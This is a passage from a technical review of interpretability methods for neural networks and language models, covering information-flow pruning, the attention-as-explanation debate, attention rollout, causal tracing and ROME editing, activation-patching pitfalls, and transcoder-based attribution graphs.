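For each setting, they trained 100 networks from different initial weights and removed one connection at a time. The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and the resulting change in accuracy or bias, from the earliest layer of connections to the last. A negative number means that removing connections with larger flows tended to cause larger drops. For MNIST, they left out the connections from the 784 pixels.

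| Data | Hidden units | Label flow and accuracy | Attribute flow and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census, small network | 3 | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census, larger network | 2 layers of 3 | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST | 5 layers of 6 | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

The best correlation, −0.77, means flow accounts for about 59% of the variation in the effect of pruning. In the last layer of every network, flow predicted little or almost none of this variation. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest this is because two output units encode the same answer, so the network can lose a connection to one of them without much harm. In the MNIST network, which has only 30 hidden units, flow was a poor predictor throughout, probably because no single connection mattered much.

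Flow was more useful for choosing several parts to weaken together. On the synthetic data, gradually weakening the parts with the most attribute flow relative to label flow reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. The MNIST network showed a similar trade-off, though it took more pruning. On the census data, choosing parts by flow also worked better than choosing them at random.

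The 2021 paper answers its title's question "in the affirmative", which is fair if "suggest" means doing better than chance. It describes the work as an initial exploration, notes that the suggested interventions varied widely in how well they performed, and warns against using the method to make real systems fair. It also gives two theoretical counterexamples. One is the familiar case of a unit whose information no later unit uses. The other is a unit that carries no information about the message but acts as a gate. If a ReLU unit receives $M+W$, where $M$ is 0 or 1, it passes $M$ on when $W$ is 0 and blocks it when $W$ is below −1. Removing $W$ opens the gate permanently, although $W$ reveals nothing about $M$.

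### Does attention explain predictions?

In a transformer, attention weights set the proportions in which each token takes in information from the others. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against reading attention weights as a map of information flow. They studied text classifiers with attention, most of them built on an older design than the transformer, and often found different attention weights that left a given prediction nearly unchanged. For example, if two words both contribute the value 3, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same total as 0.1 and 0.9.

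Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each input, whereas a real model computes them for all inputs by the same rule. They trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words, then gave the original and alternative weights to a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this classifier more, so they contained information about which words were useful. Sarpong and Commey summarise their position as being that attention is one plausible explanation, but not necessarily the only one.

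### Attention rollout

In a deep transformer there is a further problem, because by the later layers each token's list already mixes information from many tokens. High attention to the position of "key" in layer 6 may therefore mean attention to something that came from another word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the attention weights of all heads in layer $\ell$ into a matrix $W_\ell$, mix in the identity matrix $I$ to represent what each token keeps through the residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

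$$A_\ell=\tfrac12W_\ell+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=A_L\cdots A_2A_1.$$

Suppose the second of two tokens attends only to the first, and the first only to itself. After one layer, rollout attributes half of the second token's information to each token. After two such layers, the first token's share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

In the one-layer toy network, rollout gives each number a share of one half, which is reasonable because the answer depends equally on both. If we set the feed-forward layer's weights on the fetched number to zero, the first number no longer affects the answer, but rollout still gives it one half. Rollout uses only attention weights, so it can't detect what the rest of the network does with the information.

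Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout in the last layer and 0.29 for raw attention in the same layer. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so switching layers helped almost as much as using rollout. On a DistilBERT sentiment model, they compared the last layer's scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were very weak, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with no established method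 other than raw attention.

Rollout is still used, and recent studies show more clearly where it fails. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied rollout to six language models. Most of the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences looked similar.

*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) describes an even clearer failure in DINOv2-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers. On a scale where 0 means that every position receives the same mixture of the input, the model's rollout scores 0.0022. If rollout were accurate, all positions in an image would have nearly identical representations. They must be distinct, however, because the model's features are good enough to label individual pixels and estimate their depth. The paper attributes the error to what rollout omits, such as the feed-forward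 layers, and to its fixed factor of ½. Over 24 layers, that factor alone reduces the share of a token preserved through the residual stream to about one part in 17 million. DINOv2 learns its own factors instead.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout more narrowly, arguing that it is closer to how a vision transformer routes information than gradient-based heatmaps are. The paper also notes that rollout gives the same map for every class. This is a reasonable case for using rollout to describe attention, but not to explain the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that rollout scores are "neither causal effects nor guaranteed faithful attributions".

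### Where the attention dispute stands

Raw attention contains some information about what large language models rely on. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared last-layer attention with other attribution methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They randomly blanked out words with probabilities based on each method's scores, keeping the expected number of blanked words equal across methods. Keeping high-attention words preserved the output better than keeping random words in both models (average scores of 0.49 against 0.43 in one and 0.46 against 0.37 in the other). Several gradient-based methods did about equally well. But removing high-attention words disturbed the output no more than removing random words in one model (0.77 against 0.78) and barely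 more in the other (0.51 against 0.50). One possible reason is redundancy, since a review with several negative words still sounds negative after losing one.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly increased four small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones. A larger Llama model seemed to get worse, though they ran it with only two random seeds. They conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

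The experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. The increase in attention was confirmed only for tokens five positions away, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 positions. Attention weights could also accurately record where a model gets its information even if making every comma more prominent doesn't help the model.

Dangal and Shakya's second argument compares how well two models recall a name from 80 tokens earlier. OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, and the smaller Llama model did so in 58.5%. Their own measurements show that OPT's attention falls off less with distance, so this is the result expected from attention, although they say it is the opposite. A better argument for their view is that both models recalled names more accurately at longer distances, where attention is lower. Even this is uncertain,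 because the facts were also further apart in those trials.

### Wiring diagrams of attention heads

Some researchers map the relations between all of a model's attention heads instead of following a particular message. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows two kinds of map from brain imaging. A structural connectivity map shows which brain regions are physically linked, and a functional connectivity map shows which are active together.

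For heads, structural connectivity comes from the weights. One matrix, $W_{OV}^A$, determines what an earlier head A writes to the residual stream, and another, $W_{QK}^B$, determines where a later head B attends. The size of their product,

$$\lVert W_{OV}^A W_{QK}^B\rVert_F,$$

measures how strongly A's output can affect B's queries. Li and colleagues add similar terms for B's keys and values. For functional connectivity, they run the model on a large sample of text, record the size of each head's output at every token, and correlate these sizes between heads. Their main version first removes the part that the overall size of the residual stream predicts, since heads in the same layer all read the same running sum. The measure ignores what the heads write, so two heads that are active on the same tokens can correlate strongly while writing unrelated information.

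They checked the maps against known structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share some of their weights. Heads in the same group had an average functional connectivity of 0.36, compared with 0.18 for heads from different groups in the same layer. An algorithm that sorts heads into communities also kept these groups together more often than expected by chance.

A harder test used GPT-2 Small. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had used patching to identify 26 heads that help the model complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something, and had sorted them into seven roles. The communities matched these roles with a score of 0.37 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. A network with random weights scored 0.05, and shuffling the role labels gave about 0.17, so the match is better than chance but partial. Some of it may just reflect depth, because heads with the same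 role tend to be in neighbouring layers and functional connectivity is strong within layers. Shuffling labels only among heads at similar depths would be a fairer comparison.

Across all pairs of connected heads, structural and functional connectivity were almost uncorrelated in GPT-2 Small (−0.03), Pythia-160M (0.00) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.08), although the correlation reached 0.40 in Pythia's early layers.

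Li and colleagues ran no interventions, so their only causal evidence is the set of roles from the earlier patching study. They did not test whether any community performs a function, and they left out the feed-forward layers. They present the maps as a source of hypotheses, which is all the evidence supports.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, went further and ablated a community of heads. His map also comes from the weights, but he divides the size of each product by the sizes of the two matrices so that large weights alone don't create a strong link. In GPT-2 Small, one community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads, which let a model copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and replaced the output of each head in the community with its average. This removed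 94.7% of the model's ability to predict the repeat. Ablating random sets of heads, matched in number and layer, typically removed 1.9%.

Much of that difference comes from five induction heads that researchers already knew about, since ablating them alone destroyed 60.8%. To show that the map grouped the right heads with these five, Wang would have to compare the community with the same five plus 25 random heads. He also chose this community because he knew what it should do, so the result doesn't show that the map can reveal the function of an unfamiliar group.

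Such maps are most useful when there are too many interventions to try. Anyone with the weights can ablate each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, or each of its 10,296 pairs of heads, but there are more than $10^{30}$ sets of 30 heads. Wang's map pointed to one of these sets without running the model, and ablating that set then showed that it mattered for copying.

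## Causal tracing of factual recall and the test of editing

Wang could test his group of attention heads because he already knew what it should do, but activation patching can find important parts of a model without that knowledge. Its best-known use is to search for where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a version called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

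### Three runs of the model

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
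3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one state from the clean run, meaning one token's list of numbers at one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs, where $h$ is the restored state, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state are

$$\mathrm{TE}=P-P_*,\qquad \mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{*,h}-P_*.$$

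In an invented example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. Restoring the state at "Needle" in layer 15 raises it to 0.45, while restoring the state at "in" raises it only to 0.12. The total effect is 0.70 and the two indirect effects are 0.35 and 0.02, so restoring the state at "Needle" recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. The indirect effects of all states need not add up to the total effect, because several states along one route can each recover the same information.

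Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that the model recalled correctly. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first location is unsurprising because the answer is computed from there. At the second, the average gain peaked at layer 15, at 8.7 percentage points in the main text but about 6.5 in the appendix figures.

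They then restored only what the feed-forward layers or the attention layers had added. Restoring a single layer made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, the gain peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and 1.6 for attention. They also restored a state while holding the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values. Restoration then lost its effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. The answer must therefore depend on how the feed-forward layers in between process the subject's name.

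Meng and colleagues concluded from this that middle feed-forward layers recall facts when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. This pattern is an average, and in some cases the decisive token came earlier in the name, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

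If a layer stores a fact, changing its weights should change the fact. A feed-forward layer first computes the activations of its units, which Meng and colleagues call a key, $k$. A second weight matrix, $W$, then turns the key into a value, $Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes $W$ so that the subject's key $k_*$ produces a new value $v_*$:

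$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary across Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to disturb other keys as little as possible. Suppose a layer maps two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to the values (2, 0) and (0, 3), and $C$ is the identity matrix. To change the first value to (5, 1), ROME computes $\Lambda$ = (5, 1) − (2, 0) = (3, 1) and adds it to the first column of $W$. The second key still gives (0, 3) because the two keys don't overlap, but keys in real models do, so editing one value also changes others.

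ROME computes the key by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over several random opening phrases. It finds the value by searching for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes phrases such as "Pierre Curie is a".

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements. The table gives the share of prompts on which GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one, and the share of prompts about similar subjects on which it still preferred the correct answer.

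| Method | New answer, same prompt | New answer, reworded prompt | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model's text described him working with a fellow physician, but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as before the edit. The edits work in only one direction, so editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer when it is asked which landmark is in Seattle.

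ROME's edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this match with causal tracing as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

That match was between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether it holds for individual facts, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit.

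For each fact, they applied ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured its success by the rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5, half of the possible improvement. They compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer, expressed as the share of the lost probability that restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers brought back.

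If edits work best where the model stores the fact, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to account for. This ceiling cannot explain the whole result, because on reworded prompts the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation and tracing raised that by just 2.4 percentage points.

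Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks closer to causal tracing, using ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning on each. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variation that tracing produced with any of the four methods.

| Task | Goal of the edit | Added by tracing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a new, false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer from the corrupted run | 1.5 |
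| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Give the right answer despite noise in the subject | 3.2 |

Only fact forcing, which uses the same noise as causal tracing, showed a clear relation, and even for that task the choice of layer mattered far more. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for another dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They were also similar when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero.

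### Is tracing wrong, or does it answer another question?

Hase and colleagues prefer the reading that causal tracing shows where information is during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Another reading is that causal tracing fails to find where a model stores facts.

This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layers 10 to 14 together add 6 to the model's score for "Paris". An edit that makes layer 20 add 9 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, even if layer 20 had no part in recalling "Paris". The edit's success is therefore not evidence that layer 20 recalled "Paris", or that layers 10 to 14 didn't. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, in which case a successful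 edit cannot show which layer stored a particular one.

The second reading fits the evidence better, since restoring a state in the right place does bring back the answer. But that reading also weakens the original claim about storage, because a restored state contains everything the earlier layers have computed. Tracing therefore locates information in activations, not directly in weights. The test with frozen feed-forward layers is better evidence about where the recall happens, though it points to a range of layers rather than a single one. Tracing still helped somewhat with editing, because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average.

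### Noise, replaced words and the choice of score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that tracing results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. They compared adding noise with replacing the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. This peak was two to five times as high as the one from replacing the subject, depending on how many layers they restored together.

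Noise can put a model into a state that no text produces. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in GPT-2 Small, using the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found for naming a recipient. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". Some attention heads in this circuit copy the right name, "Mary", and normally give it 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention almost evenly, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention brought back only 49% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 104% when a word was replaced instead of adding noise.

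Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement over noise where possible because it keeps the model on realistic inputs. They do not call the results with noise illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

The choice of score also affects which parts of the model appear to matter. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. A probability can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss parts that work against the right answer. After the word replacement in the name task, the right name had an average probability of 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 points. Restoring one known harmful head lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to pass Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold of about 2.7, but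 they did detect the head using the logit difference.

On factual prompts, the choice of score also changed which tokens seemed important. When the subject was replaced with another, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When noise was used instead, the last token had less effect than the middle tokens by logit difference. The case for a special role of the last token is therefore weaker than the original noise tests suggested, since those tests varied the noise but did not try substituting another subject.

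Restoring several layers together also makes a peak look sharper. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, so a window's peak should not be attributed to the layer at its centre.

### Compensation after an ablation

Causal tracing tests whether restoring a part of the model is enough to recover an answer, while ablation tests whether the model needs that part. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer, restoring one is enough to recover it, but ablating one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, ablating either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it.

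Language models can also adjust to damage during a single run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts. They distinguished the layer's direct effect, which is its contribution to the answer's score while everything else stays constant, from its total effect, which is the change in the score after later layers have reacted.

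Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the answer's score. When researchers ablate that layer, a later attention layer adds 4 more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the score of the leading answer, lower it by 3 less than usual. The score then falls by 3 instead of 10, so an ablation study would greatly underestimate the layer's effect in the intact model.

These numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads, though they acknowledge that the repair is only partial. They distinguish the takeover by later attention layers from the weaker opposition of the feed-forward layers, since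 only the first resembles a backup.

Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout caused them, since it encourages redundancy. Chinchilla shows similar backup behavior but was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break a component, which would also encourage backups.

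The mouse experiments showed the same problem in brains, where silencing one side of a motor-planning area revealed little. In a language model, researchers can check for compensation directly by recording the later layers before and after an ablation. The hydra study did this only for whole layers, so it does not show whether a later layer also replaces the features that the ablated layer would have passed on.

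### A patch through a dormant pathway

Compensation can hide a part that matters. Patching can also make a part seem to matter when the model does not use it. The risk arises when researchers patch a single direction in a layer and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is the one from another input and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

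$$a_{\text{patched}}=a+(v\cdot a'-v\cdot a)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and their outgoing weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

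For the input 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and for the input 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching from 5 into 1 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, adds (2, 2, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This matches the output for the input 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The difference between the inputs in the disconnected first unit activates the dormant second one. Patching either of these two units separately would not change the output.

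To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect. In GPT-2 Small's name task, they looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched feed-forward layer 8, which had no notable role in the known circuit, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

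| What they patched | Feed-forward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding an effective direction does not show that training put the information there.

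They found the same pattern in factual recall and connected it with ROME. A ROME edit also detects the subject along one direction and writes the new answer along another, so it can create a pathway in a layer that did not store the fact. In a range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL, an intervention along one direction closely approximated ROME's edits, and removing the intervention's disconnected part reduced its rewrite scores to below 0.001. This offers a mechanism for what Hase and colleagues found.

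Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The group includes the inventors of distributed alignment search. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights map to zero, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, they remove this part from the direction of the third unit, which determines the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 then gives 1.8, while the full direction gives 5, so the test seems to reject a faithful direction.

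This calculation leaves the shortened direction at less than length 1, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because in a network with a single output, every direction that can affect the output has the same connected part. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has many outputs, and the test clearly separated the two directions in the table there.

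Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a fractional score can look large when behaviour hardly changes. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, so three with an effect of this size would change the answer. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only learn to return the second answer and probably won't work for other facts.

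The two groups agree more about how the model works than about whether to call the feed-forward effect an illusion. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues changed the answer in 70% of cases through the residual stream and 4% through the feed-forward layer, and they conclude that the feed-forward layer contains hardly any information about name position. The whole-layer patch is the most direct evidence for this, since replacing all the layer's values with the real ones from another prompt did not move the answer in the expected direction. The smaller effect is poor evidence for what the layer does on ordinary text, whether one calls it an illusion or a fact about the geometry.

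They also found that the information was spread over the attention heads of layer 8. No single head changed any answers, and the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20%, so testing one head at a time would have missed it.

### Factual recall and patching in 2026

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing produced the same broad pattern in four models, including some diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in feed-forward layers, and a late one at the answer, mainly in attention. Disabling feed-forward layers pointed to the same early site, though the peak was weaker in the diffusion models.

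The exact layer is much less stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. *Moir* (2026) found the peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3 at layer 8 before instruction tuning and layer 14 afterwards. Most of this work concerns simple facts with a subject, a relation and an object. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that such facts are the easiest case to edit and that the pattern may not extend to other kinds of learning.

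Researchers still differ on whether to use tracing before editing. *Moir* used it to choose which layers to edit, while *CounterMoral* (2026) skipped it and used a software package's default layer. Given Hase and colleagues' results, someone who only wants a good edit should try several layers and compare the resulting edits.

Patching remains the standard against which researchers judge faster methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), for example, concerns errors in the gradient-based approximation that Han and colleagues used to select units. Recent patching experiments also include more controls than early ones did. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires a patch to outperform two controls. One uses a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, to show how much of the effect depends on the particular tokens. The other patches an equal number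 of random heads from outside the circuit, to show whether any other heads would have worked as well.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests for specificity with thresholds fixed in advance. The experiments take a model state from a prompt that spells out a constraint and patch it into two other prompts, one where the constraint applies and one where it has been removed. The patch must shift the model's preference by more than 1 nat (a factor of about 2.7 in the odds) in the first and by no more than that in the second. A patch that pushes the model towards one answer whether or not the constraint applies would fail.

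Some tools also check whether a patch has pushed activations outside their normal range, a risk described in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far a patched activation lies from those in ordinary runs, allowing for how the units vary together. It flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. Distances grow with the number of units, so a limit of 2 makes sense only after rescaling. For 768 normally distributed values, an ordinary activation has a distance of about 28, the square root of 768.

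## Attribution graphs of a production language model

Patching tests parts of a model that the experimenter has chosen in advance. In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a method meant to find the steps behind an answer without having to guess them first. The method draws these steps as a diagram called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

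An attribution graph describes Claude indirectly, through a second model that researchers train to imitate parts of it, so the graph is only as trustworthy as the imitation is accurate.

### A model that imitates the model

Feed-forward layers make a computation hard to follow because a single concept typically involves many units, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) therefore replaces such a layer with a transcoder, a wider layer that learns to produce the same output from the same input with only a few features active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes what a layer represents, a transcoder imitates the layer's computation.

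Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

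JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the real layer's output and $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert$ is the combined length of everything feature $i$ writes, across all the layers it writes to. The second term favours using few features.

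Features that write to many layers keep graphs short, because models often repeat a signal from layer to layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced that chain to features in the first layer.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for an 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop the method.

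Replacing all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder produces the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of tests. The test was demanding because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and because errors in early layers carry over into later ones. Still, a replacement whose top prediction differs from the original's half the time can't be used to explain a particular answer without further correction.

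### From one prompt to a graph

Researchers correct the transcoder's errors separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and add the difference between each layer's output and the transcoder's as an error term. If a layer outputs 10 and the transcoder 8, the error term is 2. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

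The error terms guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose an experimenter then changes an earlier activation, so that the real layer outputs 14 and the transcoder outputs 9. The error term stays at 2, so the transcoder's output plus the error term is 11, which is 3 less than the real layer's output.

Freezing attention makes the effects between features linear, apart from each feature's threshold. The direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

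$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects on $t$ add up to its total input. For example, one feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 contributes 6, another contributes −2 and an error term contributes 1, so the total is 5. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no incoming edges, so any trail that reaches one stops there.

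Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the method takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ now holds these rescaled values, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

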